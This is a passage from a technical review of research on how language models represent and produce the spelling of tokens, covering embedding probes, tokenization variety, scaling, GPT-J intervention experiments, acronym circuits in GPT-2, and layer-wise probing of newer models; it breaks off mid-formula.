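However, the score of 50.1 is strangely low. Under the three-letter tokenizer, short words such as " the" and " she" are still single tokens, and the whole-word experiment showed that a model can learn something about the letters of such tokens from normal text. The first part of a word also limits what can follow, which should affect that part's embedding, as merge order did in the scrambled text. Spelling rules are probably a real source of letter information, but the 30 points are not a clean measure of it. These tokens are also all very short, and nanoGPT's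 embeddings contain much less letter information about long tokens.

### Many tokenizations of one word

A misspelling or a missing space can change all of a word's tokens. For example, "dictionary" has different tokens with and without a space, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". These all mean the same thing, so a model predicts text better if it treats them alike. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that this pushes the model to store letters during training. It could memorise each equivalence separately, but storing the letters would cover all of them, including tokenizations that did not appear in training.

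This works only if words appear in many forms. Kaushal and Mahowald searched a sixth of the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J, for 466 common words of eight or more letters, allowing for one wrong, missing or extra letter. They estimate that such a word has 213 tokenizations on average. Capital letters and the surrounding characters account for about 13 of these, and most of the others probably come from misspellings and variants.

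They tested the idea on word vectors, which are much cheaper to train than a language model. Their method, an older one without layers, learns a vector for each token by predicting it from its neighbours. In the training text, they re-cut a certain share of the words at random into other valid tokens. " Schematics", normally "sche", "mat" and "ics", could become "schema" and "tics", or "schematic" and "s". They then ran their letter probes on the vectors:

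| Share of words re-cut at random | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63.2 |
| 5% | 66.0 |
| 10% | 65.6 |
| 20% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 62.3 |

Vectors for whole words scored 60.6, and random vectors scored about 47. Variety therefore helps only in small amounts. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that with more variety each token occurs less often, which matters in a training text of only 1.1 billion characters. The gain of 2.8 points is small but was consistent across repeated runs.

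It was still unclear in 2022 whether the result holds for language models. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) have since trained language models on randomly varied tokens in *StochasTok*, and found that this greatly changes the models' internal vectors and lets them capture details of spelling. So language models can learn about letters when researchers deliberately vary the tokenization, but this doesn't show how much they learn from the variety already in ordinary text.

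Watkins objects that this proposal explains why spelling would be useful to a model but not how training finds it. The objection is fair, and the work on merge order partly answers it. Where the tokenizer splits text depends on the letters, so a model that learns which tokens tend to be neighbours also learns some information about their letters, without having to discover spelling as a solution to a problem.

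### Text that spells words out

Some documents contain more direct evidence of spelling. Liu and colleagues list pronunciation guides in dictionaries, alphabetical lists, typos, and words written with dashes or spaces between the letters. They didn't test whether models learn spelling from any of these, and most of what follows is conjecture.

Text that puts spaces between a word's letters shows its spelling most directly, but it is probably not the main source of spelling knowledge, since the probes on GPT-J did no better on frequent tokens, which are more likely to appear in this form. A fine-tuning experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests that spelled-out words teach a model little about other words. After they trained the largest T5 model on a list of words with their spellings, it could spell 90 percent of rare words that were not on the list, compared with 65 percent when they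 left its encoder (the part that reads the word) unchanged. For the most common words, the figure rose only from 66 to 68 percent. Rare words consist of several tokens, which may also occur in words on the list, whereas most common words are a single token, so the list contains nothing about them.

A model might get around this by combining spelled-out words with alphabetical lists. Watkins imagines a model that can already spell "the" and often sees "this" shortly after it in such lists. "This" then probably also starts with t, and its second letter is likely h. If both guesses are right, the order of the list means that the third letter is e or later. Doing this for the entire vocabulary would be like solving a Sudoku in 50,000 dimensions. The probes on GPT-J found first letters only slightly more often than second ones. That is weak evidence against lists, because alphabetical lists also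 sort words by their second and third letters.

Rhymes could also teach a model how words end. A model trained on song lyrics that rhyme "beat" with "complete" might reasonably but wrongly infer that "complete" ends in "eat". Neither Watkins nor Liu and colleagues tested this.

Models' spelling mistakes give some support to the idea that they learn from the sound of words. GPT-3 has never heard speech, yet it spelled " Nixon" as N-I-C-K-S-O-N, " align" as A-L-I-N-E and " diabetes" as D-I-A-B-E-T-I-S. The image generators that used T5 made similar mistakes, such as "accomidate" and "Torondo", while those that used ByT5 did not. Liu and colleagues suspect that the source is online pronunciation guides. A commenter on Watkins's post instead suggests misspellings that someone then corrects, since people tend to misspell words the way they sound. Either source would produce these errors, and rhymes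 might too.

Another commenter on the post thinks that material from word games matters most, such as Scrabble dictionaries, anagrams and lists of words without an e. The commenter suggests checking this by searching a large body of text for passages that change a model's weights in the same direction as training on a spelling task does. That would test all of these conjectures at once, and much more directly than anything above.

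Sato and Sasano acknowledge that they did not remove word lists and spelling rules from their training text, so these may have contributed to nanoGPT's 66.7 percent on normal text. But such lists and rules can't explain the 58.2 percent on scrambled text, where no list or spelled-out word remains intact.

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, argue that text contains very little direct evidence of spelling because writers don't bother to mention what any reader can see. They compare it to common-sense facts, which people also rarely write down. More formally, they claim that the mutual information between a word's context X and its characters C,

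I(X; C) = E[log (p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)))],

is close to zero. Taken literally, this can't be right. Each spelling belongs to one word, so a context that narrows down the word narrows down its letters just as much, and contexts say a lot about which word is coming. What ordinary text mostly lacks is anything that connects the number of a token with its letters. The informal argument stands.

### Model size and training time

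Liu and colleagues measured how spelling improves with size, using words from Wiktionary that they grouped by frequency. They fine-tuned T5 on spelling but left its encoder unchanged. PaLM, a larger Google model, received no such training, only 20 examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of English words spelled exactly:

| Model | Parameters | Most common 1% of words | Rarest half of words |
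|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | 250 million | 14 | 29 |
| T5 XXL | 11 billion | 66 | 65 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 84 | 69 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 99 | 97 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 100 | 99 |

Liu and colleagues called the near-perfect scores at the bottom of this table the "spelling miracle" to stress how hard it is to infer a token's spelling only from where it occurs. Scores were lower in other languages. The largest PaLM model averaged 92 percent over seven languages and scored only 63 percent in Thai.

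A model with 8 billion parameters can apparently spell reliably, although Liu and colleagues concluded that this takes more than 100 billion. Hiraoka and Inui gave models three examples and asked them to spell single tokens. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, got 94.4 percent right, while Amber, with 6.7 billion, got only 58.9 percent. Each model spelled tokens from its own vocabulary, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a 35-point gap between models of similar size suggests that training data and design also matter a great deal.

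Models start to learn letter information early in training. Sato and Sasano probed nanoGPT at five checkpoints and found that accuracy rose from 61.4 percent at the first to 66.7 percent at the last, so the model had reached about two thirds of its final margin over chance by the first checkpoint. The smaller BERT-Tiny rose from 55.2 to 60.8 percent over 18 checkpoints, and its progress slowed towards the end.

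Cosma and colleagues describe a different pattern, in which the skill stays near zero for a long time and then appears suddenly. They trained small models on 19 artificial tasks, 12 of which involve letters, such as deleting every r or reversing each word. Each word is a random string of four, six or eight letters, stored as a single token. Once a task changes a word, the result no longer matches a token, so it appears as separate letters. These outputs are the model's only evidence of how its tokens are spelled.

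The jump came later with larger vocabularies and longer words, and earlier with larger models. With 8,192 four-letter words, a model of 10 million parameters had not learned the letter tasks after 750,000 training steps. One with 45 million parameters began to succeed at 180,000 steps, and one with 150 million at 81,000.

Cosma and colleagues explain the jump with percolation theory, which studies how a network becomes connected as links are added. Here the links are between tokens and their letters, and the model learns them one by one. Once the number of links passes a threshold, separate clusters join up and the model can suddenly generalise. For a vocabulary of V words with K letters each, the theory predicts that the time to the jump grows with √(V × K), so doubling the vocabulary should multiply that time by about 1.41. The published figures closely match this prediction. With 16,384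 words, the two larger models needed 260,000 and 110,000 steps, which is 1.44 and 1.36 times as many as with half that vocabulary.

The suddenness may come partly from the scoring, which counts an answer only if it is entirely right. Each sentence has 16 words, so if every word has four letters, reversing them means getting 64 letters right. If errors were independent, a model with 90 percent accuracy per letter would produce a perfect answer about once in 850 attempts, while one with 99 percent would do so about half the time. Steady progress on single letters would then look like a jump. Cosma and colleagues reply that measures giving partial credit change at the same point, but the evidence they cite is earlier work on a different task. Their random words also lack the grammar, meaning and spelling rules from which nanoGPT seems to learn gradually. The two results are therefore compatible,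 because a model can slowly gather information about letters long before it can carry out a task that needs all of them.

These results are harder to apply to large models. When Cosma and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and LLaMA 2, their basic model never learned the letter tasks. Much larger models with such tokenizers do learn to spell, so we can't infer much about them from the failure of a model with 10 million parameters. Cosma and colleagues expect the growing vocabularies of new models to make letters harder to learn, but by their own results, greater model size makes letters easier to learn.

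Sato and Sasano say it remains unclear which clues matter in larger models. Large models train on natural text with similar tokenizers, so the clues that nanoGPT uses are available to them too. But with token lengths matched, probes on GPT-J's embeddings reach 84 percent, 17 points more than on nanoGPT's. GPT-J may learn more from the same clues, or it may also combine rare evidence, such as alphabetical lists, that a small model can't use. The controlled experiments deal almost entirely with whether a token contains a given letter. They show how a model could learn that "Phoenix" contains an x, and perhaps that the x is next to a cut, but not how it learns all seven letters in order.

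We can learn little about this from the newest commercial models, because their developers may have trained them on questions about letters. Rabe and colleagues present examples from January 2026 as evidence that recent models had been trained specifically on the r's in "strawberry".

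## Does the model use the first-letter information in its embeddings?

A probe can find first-letter information in an embedding even if the model doesn't use it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Watkins and Bloom tested whether GPT-J uses this information by altering the embeddings and checking whether the model's answers changed.

The experiment used first letters because it needed a question that GPT-J can answer in one forward pass. When asked whether a token contains a given letter, GPT-J answers yes almost every time. The prompt states that " heaven" begins with H and " same" begins with S, then gives a third token and leaves its first letter for the model to complete. GPT-J gave the correct letter for 96.7 percent of a sample of more than 20,000 tokens.

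### Twenty-six directions

Kaushal and Mahowald's letter probes had hidden layers. Watkins and Bloom found that linear probes detect letter presence almost as well, and then trained 26 linear probes for first letters, one per letter. Each computes e·w + b from an embedding e and flags the token if the result is positive. The weights w, which give the letter's direction, have 4,096 entries, as many as the embedding, so one can compare the two vectors by their cosine similarity,

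cos(e, w) = e·w / (‖e‖ ‖w‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Picking the letter whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with the embedding gives the right first letter for 98.7 percent of the 46,893 tokens that consist only of letters. For most tokens just one of the 26 values is positive, and even that one is small.

The 98.7 percent score comes from a test on the whole vocabulary, including the tokens used in training, so it doesn't measure accuracy on unseen tokens. Hiraoka and Inui, working with newer models, could not extract character information from embeddings with a linear classifier, so they used probes with hidden layers. Watkins and Bloom answer the worry about overfitting by saying they only want to know whether GPT-J uses these particular directions. That is reasonable, but they also treat the closeness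 of 98.7 and 96.7 as a hint that it does. This is weak evidence, because any two methods that are nearly always right will have similar scores, and these two mostly failed on different tokens.

### Subtracting a letter

The intervention takes a token's embedding e and the probe direction w for its own first letter, and replaces the embedding with

e′ = e − k (e·w / ‖w‖²) w.

With k = 0, the embedding is unchanged. With k = 1, its component along the letter's direction disappears, with k = 2 that component is reversed, and larger values move the embedding further in the opposite direction. Watkins and Bloom replaced the original embedding in the prompt with e′ and prompted GPT-J for the first letter. For comparison, they also applied the nearest-direction method to e′.

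| k | GPT-J names the wrong letter | Nearest direction is the wrong letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 25.6% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 97.5% |

(For k = 1 and k = 2, the GPT-J figures come from samples of about a thousand tokens.)

Removing the component along the first-letter direction lowers GPT-J's accuracy by only about two points, to 94.5 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-J ignores the direction, because the embedding can still indicate the right letter after the subtraction. At k = 1, the cosine for the token's own letter is exactly zero, but the other 25 are usually negative, so the right letter can still have the highest cosine, as it does for " Meg". The nearest-direction method is still right for 74.4 percent of tokens.

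The result rules out the possibility that GPT-J applies the same cut-offs as the probes. The constant b is negative in all 26 probes, so once e·w is zero, the probe for the token's own letter classifies that letter as absent. With those cut-offs, GPT-J would have failed on every token. It could still be comparing the letters with one another.

At k = 2, where the right letter's cosine becomes negative, GPT-J fails on a quarter of tokens. Watkins and Bloom also tested k = 5, 8, 11 and so on up to 29. GPT-J's answer changed to E at k = 5 for " neg", to D at k = 11 for " administration", and to A at k = 14 for "han". In all three cases, the wrong answer is the token's second letter. For " contact", the answer stayed C throughout.

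Across 1,052 tokens, the first wrong answer was the token's second letter in 41.7 percent of cases, its third in 24.3 percent, its fourth in 10.7 percent and its fifth in 5.4 percent. It was a letter that the token doesn't contain in only 13.7 percent of cases.

The nearest-direction method makes similar mistakes. When it fails at k = 1, it picks another letter of the token two times out of three, most often the second letter. This happens because first-letter directions also respond somewhat to later letters. When a token's 26 cosines are ranked, the first letter is almost always at the top and the token's other letters are often close behind, so lowering the first letter's cosine tends to put one of them at the top. GPT-J's errors follow the same curve, which suggests that it uses something close to these directions.

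A baseline would have strengthened this argument. Guessing common letters would match some letter of the token fairly often, and second letters are frequently vowels. Still, no single guess would match the second letter of 42 percent of tokens.

### What happens to the meaning

A large enough change will make any embedding unusable, so Watkins and Bloom checked whether GPT-J had lost the token's meaning along with its first letter. They inserted the altered embedding into a prompt for a typical definition.

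GPT-J stops naming H as the first letter of the token " hatred" at k = 2, where it answers A instead. It still defines the token as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility toward someone or something" at both k = 2 and k = 10. At k = 20 the definition is circular (a feeling of hatred), and at k = 40 it is "a person who is not a member of a particular group". GPT-J therefore gets the word's meaning right but its first letter wrong over a wide range of k.

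The gap between losing the first letter and losing the definition varies by word. " Missile" also loses its first letter at k = 2 but keeps its full definition only up to k = 5, while "write" loses its W at k = 14 and keeps its definition up to k = 20. Watkins and Bloom tested 189 words this way, and almost all kept their meaning after losing their first letter. These were favourable cases, though, because Watkins and Bloom had selected whole English words for which GPT-J's answer had switched to the second letter.

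The strange definitions at high k are unrelated to letters, because group members, small round objects and holes in the ground also appear after a push in a random direction that moves the embedding far enough from the average of all embeddings. Watkins and Bloom don't report whether a random push of the same length also changes the first letter. The definitions are partial evidence that it doesn't, since general damage to the embedding should have affected them too.

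### Adding a letter

The reverse experiment is better evidence because it predicts which wrong answer GPT-J will give. Random damage to an embedding could make GPT-J wrong, but it could not make it name a letter the experimenters had chosen. For each of 100 tokens, Watkins and Bloom picked three other letters at random and, in separate trials, added a small multiple of each letter's probe vector to the token's embedding. GPT-J named the added letter in 94 percent of the 300 trials. In the 18 failures it named the original letter, and 16 of those involved Q, X, Y or Z, whose probe vectors are the shortest and so changed the embedding least. When the vectors were rescaled so that every letter changed the embedding by the same amount, the success rate rose to 98 percent.

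The cost is some of the token's meaning. A typical GPT-J embedding lies at a distance of 1.0 from the average embedding, and the furthest lies at 1.3, which gives a scale for the pushes:

| Length of the added vector | GPT-J names the added letter | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Almost never | Mostly intact |
| 0.61 | 98% | Sometimes drifts |
| 1.21 | Nearly always | Mostly lost |

At the middle setting, GPT-J still defines "bit" as a unit of information, whether it takes the first letter to be D, W or L. But it defines "artisan" with an added V as someone who lives in a rural area and works in the fields. At the highest setting, it defines " bare" with an added S as "to make a hole in the ground".

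The lowest setting deserves more attention than the post gives it, because real embeddings lean only very slightly towards their letter's direction. Even the middle push is probably much larger than the difference between a real token that starts with b and one that starts with w. The experiment shows that GPT-J responds to these directions when the signal is strong, but it is less certain how much the model relies on them at their natural strength.

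### Why GPT-J withstands so much subtraction

The nearest-direction method fails at k = 1.14 on average. A plot of the k at which GPT-J fails has much the same shape, stretched by a factor of about four. Watkins and Bloom infer that cosine similarity with the probe directions is a major factor in how GPT-J finds first letters, but that other mechanisms must contribute. They point to tokens like " contact" as a sign that the first-letter information takes more than one form.

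One possible explanation is that the model has memorised which letter each token starts with. It can still define the words, which shows that the rest of the embedding still identifies the token, so the layers could identify " contact" and retrieve its first letter. Hiraoka and Inui's work on newer models makes this more plausible, because the later layers of those models supply letters that the embedding doesn't fully contain.

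However, the factor of four doesn't require a second source. A probe finds a direction that separates the tokens well, but the model may use a different one. If the two directions differ by an angle θ, the subtraction lowers the component along the model's direction by only cos θ times as much as it would if they coincided. At about 75 degrees, cos θ is roughly a quarter, so the subtraction would have to be four times as large to have the same effect. Training fresh probes on the altered embeddings would show how much first-letter information remained, but the post reports no such test.

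### How GPT-2 moves letters into an acronym

To name a word's first letter, the model must also carry that letter from the word's position in the text to the position where the answer belongs. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) traces this step in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, the parallel units that carry information between positions. Given "The Cane Knee Lender (", the model continues with C, K and L. Across 800 such prompts, the correct letter scored on average 2.22 higher than the best wrong letter, which makes it about nine times as likely. The acronyms were unusual, such as WVZ for "Wreck Vibe Zipper", so that the model could not have memorised them.

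For these prompts, García-Carrasco and colleagues chose words that the tokenizer splits after the capital, as in " C" and "ane", so each first letter is its own token and the model only has to copy it. The circuit shows how the model copies these letters, but not how it finds the first letter of a whole-word token.

They located the circuit by activation patching. To see what matters for the L in "CKL", they ran the model on a prompt with "Tandem" in place of "Lender", then copied vectors from that run into the original one and measured how far the score of L fell. Up to about layer 8, the score fell when they replaced vectors at the position of the capital letter. After that, it fell when they replaced vectors at the last position, where the model makes its prediction, so something had moved the letter from one position to the other. They then patched single heads and identified four that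 matter: 8.11 (head 11 in layer 8), 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. Head 8.11 attends mostly to the capital letter the model must predict next. The MLPs did not matter, as expected for a task that consists of moving information.

The weights of these "letter mover heads" confirm their role. García-Carrasco and colleagues passed the embedding of each capital letter through the heads' output weights and converted the result into token scores. For a capital with a space before it, the four heads together raised the score of the same capital without the space. The calculation uses no prompts, so the result can't be an accident of the dataset.

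To copy the right letter, the heads must select the right word. For the second and third letters, they can do this using the letters already written. García-Carrasco and colleagues showed this by changing those letters, which made the predictions considerably worse. The circuit's other four heads provide a weaker version of the same information by a longer route. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 pass information from one word's capital to the next, and head 5.8 helps carry it to the end of the prompt.

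The first letter has no predecessor, so the model needs another way to find the first word. GPT-2 adds a vector encoding position to each token, but swapping these vectors between the first and third words barely changed where head 8.11 attended. The heads use the share of attention that goes to the very start of the text as a clue to position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and this share generally shrinks as more tokens come in between. Swapping it between the first and third words, in the heads where it mattered, strongly shifted head 8.11's attention. Swapping the position vectors as well made the model, on average, begin the acronym with the third word's letter.

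To measure how much of the behaviour the eight heads explain, García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced every head's output with its average over the dataset, after which the model could no longer do the task. They then restored the heads one by one. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the third letter's score from about 1 below that of the highest-scoring wrong letter to about 2 above it. With all eight restored and the other 136 still averaged, the model did as well on these prompts as the intact model, or slightly better.

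### Hidden first letters in newer models

Completing an acronym of whole-word tokens is harder. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer model at Anthropic that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "Digital" and "DAG" are each one token, so the model has to get three letters from three words and find the token that combines them.

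Ameisen and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a few active units, called features, to imitate an MLP. Three features respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, and all promote features for producing a token that starts with D. Features for "Analytics" promote a second letter A, and those for "Group" promote a final G. From layer 13 on, these feed into features for "DA" and then for "DAG". To test these connections, they reversed the sign of each group of features in the original model. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and reversing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features.

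This is direct evidence that a model can use first letters it has never received as separate tokens, although it comes from a single prompt. It doesn't show whether the D comes from the embedding or whether the early layers recognise the word and supply its initial. The method also holds attention fixed, so it can't explain how the model selects the right word, which the GPT-2 study does explain.

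For sounds, researchers have traced more of the path from embedding to output within one model. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe to find the sounds of a word in its Llama 3.2 embedding. They then subtracted the direction for the vowel in "leet" and added the one for the vowel in "let". As they made this change larger, the model's rhymes tended to switch to the new vowel. Patching showed that head 13 in layer 12 carries much of the information about a word's sound to the position where the rhyme belongs, much as the letter movers do for letters in GPT-2.

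The most thorough recent test also concerns the sound at the start of a word. English uses "an" before a vowel sound, as in "an hour" but "a university". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, trained a linear probe on embeddings of tokens like "banana" and "apple", whose spelling and sound agree, and tested it on exceptions like "hour". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly in Llama 3.2, 39 of 41 in Qwen2.5 and 49 of 50 in Gemma 3, so the direction the probe learned tracks sound rather than the first letter. After removing that direction from every embedding, Kim and Lee trained new probes, with and without hidden layers, and these did no better than chance. Evidently the embeddings contain no other copy of this information that a probe can find, unlike first-letter information in GPT-J.

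They also invented tokens, so that the models could not have memorised which article goes with them. Each invented token had a random embedding that matched the statistics of real embeddings, with an adjustable component along the sound direction. When a model translated a Chinese sentence containing such a token into English, its preference moved from "a" to "an" as the component rose from the average for consonants to the average for vowels. So a change as large as the average difference between real tokens was enough, whereas GPT-J's embeddings had to be moved so far that their meanings were distorted.

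The article comes before the noun, so the model must already represent a likely noun when it chooses between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found this in Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, already has active features for "accountant", which lead it to write "an". Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely in cases where a model had wrongly preferred "a". Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default.

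Kim and Lee then looked for a direction representing the sound of the expected noun in the vector from which the model predicts the article. They fitted a linear map from this vector to the one from which the model predicts the noun a step later, and used the map in reverse to translate the sound direction from the noun vector to the article vector. When they set the article vector's component along this direction to its average for the other article, the model switched articles in 84 to 90 percent of cases at the best layers.

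The same direction had only weak and inconsistent effects when Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether an invented noun begins with a vowel sound. So a direction that controls one behaviour can have little effect on another that seems to need the same fact. Watkins and Bloom's result is also limited to one kind of prompt, so it doesn't establish that GPT-J uses its first-letter directions when it spells out a word.

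## How does a model spell a token out letter by letter?

A model needs one forward pass for each letter it spells and one more to stop. To spell " Nixon", GPT-3 has to predict the N from the prompt alone, then the second letter from the prompt plus "N-". An early mistake therefore changes the input for every later letter.

### A tree of possible spellings

Watkins built a tool, SpellGPT, that draws the model's possible next letters as a tree. Each node has up to 27 branches, one for each letter and one for ending the word, and thicker branches are more probable. The probability of a whole spelling is the product of the probabilities of the branches along its path, including the one that ends the word.

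GPT-3 spells about 85 percent of tokens correctly when it always takes the most probable branch. In one batch of 500 random tokens, it spelled 420 correctly. The test was slightly lenient because the script cut each answer to the token's length, so a correct spelling followed by extra letters would have passed. But some errors came from the prompt, whose only example was T-A-B-L-E. GPT-3 spelled "ktop" as T-A-B-L and " Taliban" as T-A-B-L-A-N-I, but it spelled " Taliban" correctly when the example was "wings" or "crush".

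Many of the 80 failures are what one would expect if each letter depends partly on the letters already written. GPT-3 spelled " redundancy" as REDUCATION, and after R-E-D-U-C, "-ation" is a likely ending whatever the token is. It also began " despise" as DISCIPL. Other spellings start and end correctly but have wrong letters in between, such as JUDICES for " justices". With fragments of words, GPT-3 often spelled the word that the fragment usually belongs to, so "pected" became EXPECT and "uthor" became AUTHO (the script cut both off).

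Watkins also showed how far the written letters can pull the model away from the token. After a request to spell " Nixon", Watkins added "I-R-E-P-R-E-S-E-N-T-" as the start of the answer. GPT-3 carried on with a hyphenated and not very grammatical statement that mentioned the Seventies and the Cold War. The token still influenced the topic, but the model was no longer spelling it. (Watkins chose among the probable branches by hand, so the wording is partly Watkins's own.)

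Writing the letters down also helps. GPT-J wrongly answered yes when Watkins and Bloom asked it whether " peace" contains a g, but it produced no g when they asked it to spell the word or list its letters. They suggest that the extra forward passes allow a sequence of steps that isn't possible in a one-word answer.

### How well four newer models spell

The most detailed study of the process is by Hiraoka and Inui, who examined Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Amber 6.7B. They had first tried models of around 3 billion parameters, but these did not spell well enough to be worth studying.

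The test used every token in each model's vocabulary that consists of a space followed by at least five lowercase letters. The number of tokens ranged from 6,130 for Amber to 47,833 for Gemma, including fragments such as " somew" and " immedi". The test excluded words split into several tokens because the splits reveal letters. For example, if "tokens" ends in a separate token "s", the model can copy its last letter. The prompt spelled out "hello", "world" and "orange" with spaces between the letters and then gave the target token. An answer counted as correct only if it had every letter and no extra ones.

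Llama 3 scored 94.4 percent and Amber 58.9 percent, but the gap is smaller letter by letter. Spelling a seven-letter token takes eight correct choices, including the choice to stop. If errors were independent, these scores would correspond to about 99.3 and 93.6 percent accuracy per choice. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time. Accuracy then fell with each position but was still above 70 percent at the fifth letter.

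Longer tokens were not much harder to spell. If Amber made each choice with 93.6 percent accuracy, it should spell about 67 percent of five-letter tokens and 37 percent of fourteen-letter ones correctly, but Hiraoka and Inui found that accuracy stayed fairly flat between those lengths. The later letters of long tokens must therefore be easier than the average letter. This makes sense if the model also uses the letters it has already written, since few English words continue "i m m e d i a t" with anything but an e or an i.

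### How much the embedding supplies

Hiraoka and Inui then tested how much of this spelling the token's embedding could provide. Their probes for the first five letters did well on the first letter in the three models with large vocabularies, but the gap between the probes and the models' own spelling widened with each later letter. Probes on Amber's embeddings scored much lower, even for the first letter.

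Their heading for this result is "Embeddings do not Know Characters", which seems to contradict the successful probes on GPT-J and other models. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Source | What the probe predicts | Model | Tokens available for training | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins and Bloom | First letter | GPT-J | Up to 46,893, also used for testing | Linear | 98.7% |
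| Sato and Sasano | Whether a given letter occurs | GPT-J | Varies by letter | Hidden layers | 84.0% (guessing: 50%) |
| Kim and Lee | Whether the word starts with a vowel sound | Llama 3.2 3B | 8,934 | Linear | 99.9% |
| Hiraoka and Inui | First letter | Llama 3 8B | About 17,800 | Hidden layers | Over 80% |
| Hiraoka and Inui | First letter | Amber | About 5,500 | Hidden layers | Much lower |

Part of the disagreement comes from the task, since the probes in Sato and Sasano had to detect only whether a letter occurs, not where. The choice of tokens also matters. GPT-J's list includes short tokens, which are easier, and variants such as " Peace" and "peace", so a probe may have been trained on a near-copy of the token it classifies. Hiraoka and Inui's selection rules exclude short tokens and such variants.

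The small number of training tokens probably hurt Amber most. Itzhak and Levy found that their spelling network did better with more examples, although a few thousand were enough to extract a good deal of spelling information. Hiraoka and Inui argue that the small dataset is unlikely to be the cause, because probes on Amber's later layers did reasonably well with the same number of tokens. That argument is weak because the vector near the end of the network is already close to the form from which the model predicts the letter, and a probe needs far fewer examples to learn a simple pattern than a complicated one.

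Hiraoka and Inui report in a footnote, without figures, that they could extract nothing from embeddings with a linear probe. Differences between models do not explain this, because linear probes worked for Acharya and colleagues, whose models included a Llama 3 of the same size. Kim and Lee trained a linear probe for sound on smaller models, and it also separated tokens that start with a vowel letter from the rest almost perfectly, though this is easier than choosing among 26 letters. Their models also use a single table for input and output, so the vector for " apple" has to help the model predict " apple" after "an". Training therefore directly favors storing this distinction in the table.

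These results only partly explain how a model spells a token. Embeddings usually contain the first letter and partial information about the others, and GPT-J's answers change when experimenters alter the first-letter information. But no probe has read spellings from embeddings nearly as accurately as Llama 3 writes them.

It is still unclear whether the layers extract the missing letters from the embedding or supply them from their own weights. Amber provides the best evidence for the second possibility, because it spells more than half of its tokens from embeddings that seem to contain few letters. But this evidence is weak because there were so few tokens to train the probe on.

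### When the next letter appears

Hiraoka and Inui trained the same kind of probe on the output of every layer to trace the letters through the network. Each probe receives the vector at the position just before the letter it predicts. For the k in "token", the input is "token : t o" and the probe receives the vector at the final "o".

In three of the models, the probes' accuracy was moderate in the early layers, fell in the middle, and then rose sharply until they were almost always right. Hiraoka and Inui call this jump the "breakthrough". In Llama 3 it came at about 45 percent of the network's depth. Amber had no early peak, and its jump was smaller. When the researchers separated the letters with slashes instead of spaces, the jump came at about the same layer. They conclude that the embedding lacks much of the spelling and that the middle and later layers reconstruct it.

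The probe's high accuracy in the late layers shows when the prediction forms, but not where the spelling came from. The model computes its next token from the last layer's vector at this same position, so if it is about to write a k, that vector must make k likely. A probe there should do about as well as the model, and it does. Hiraoka and Inui treat this match as a check on their method, and they note that later layers come to resemble the token about to appear.

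The jump has at least two possible explanations. The layers at that depth may compute the letter, or attention may copy a letter that earlier layers computed at the target token's position. Deciding between them would require probing the target token's vector across the layers, but Hiraoka and Inui probed it only at the embedding.

The same problem affects another of their findings. In Llama 3 and Gemma, accuracy dropped between the embedding and the first layer, which they took to mean that the first layer may disrupt the letter information. But the embedding of a colon or of a written "o" contains no information about the target token. The first point on the curve can be high only if it comes from the target token's embedding, whereas the next point comes from a different position. If so, the drop means only that attention had not yet moved the letter information to that position.

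Studies that probed the word itself found a lot of letter information in the early layers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, probes for letter counts scored above 90 percent in the first layers when they read individual tokens, but below 80 percent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

Acharya and colleagues applied the same linear probe to a word's tokens in a neutral sentence and to the last position of a prompt such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. At that last position, the probe's accuracy peaked about a tenth of the way through the network, at a similar level in every model. It rose again after the halfway point, much more in large models than in small ones. They suggest that the early peak is spelling information that attention carries over from the neighbouring word. Hiraoka and Inui's curves are similar, which suggests that the two-stage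 pattern is not limited to spelling prompts.

Most of the late rise disappears when the prompt mentions the word without asking the question, so the rise depends on the question. It also can't be a simple copy of what a linear probe finds at the word. For the last letter, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 26 points above the baseline at the answer position and 31 at the word, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 43 at the answer position and 34 at the word.

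Acharya and colleagues offer three explanations for this surplus: the model may combine information from several tokens, compute something new, or put existing information into a form that a linear probe can decode more easily. The first can't explain Hiraoka and Inui's jump, because all their targets were single tokens, but either of the other two might.

For questions about the letter at a given position, about 70 percent of the gain over the neutral sentence required a question about that letter. A different question about the word's characters, such as how long it is, added nothing. This would fit a mechanism that delivers only the requested letter to the answer position, not the whole spelling, but Acharya and colleagues don't draw a conclusion about how it works.

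### Neurons and attention at the jump

Hiraoka and Inui also looked for the components responsible. They started with the neurons of the MLPs, the single units whose activations these small networks combine. For each neuron, they estimated how much the probability of the correct letter rises as the neuron's activation goes from zero to its actual value w̄, in 20 steps:

attribution = (w̄ / 20) × [P′(w̄/20) + P′(2w̄/20) + … + P′(w̄)],

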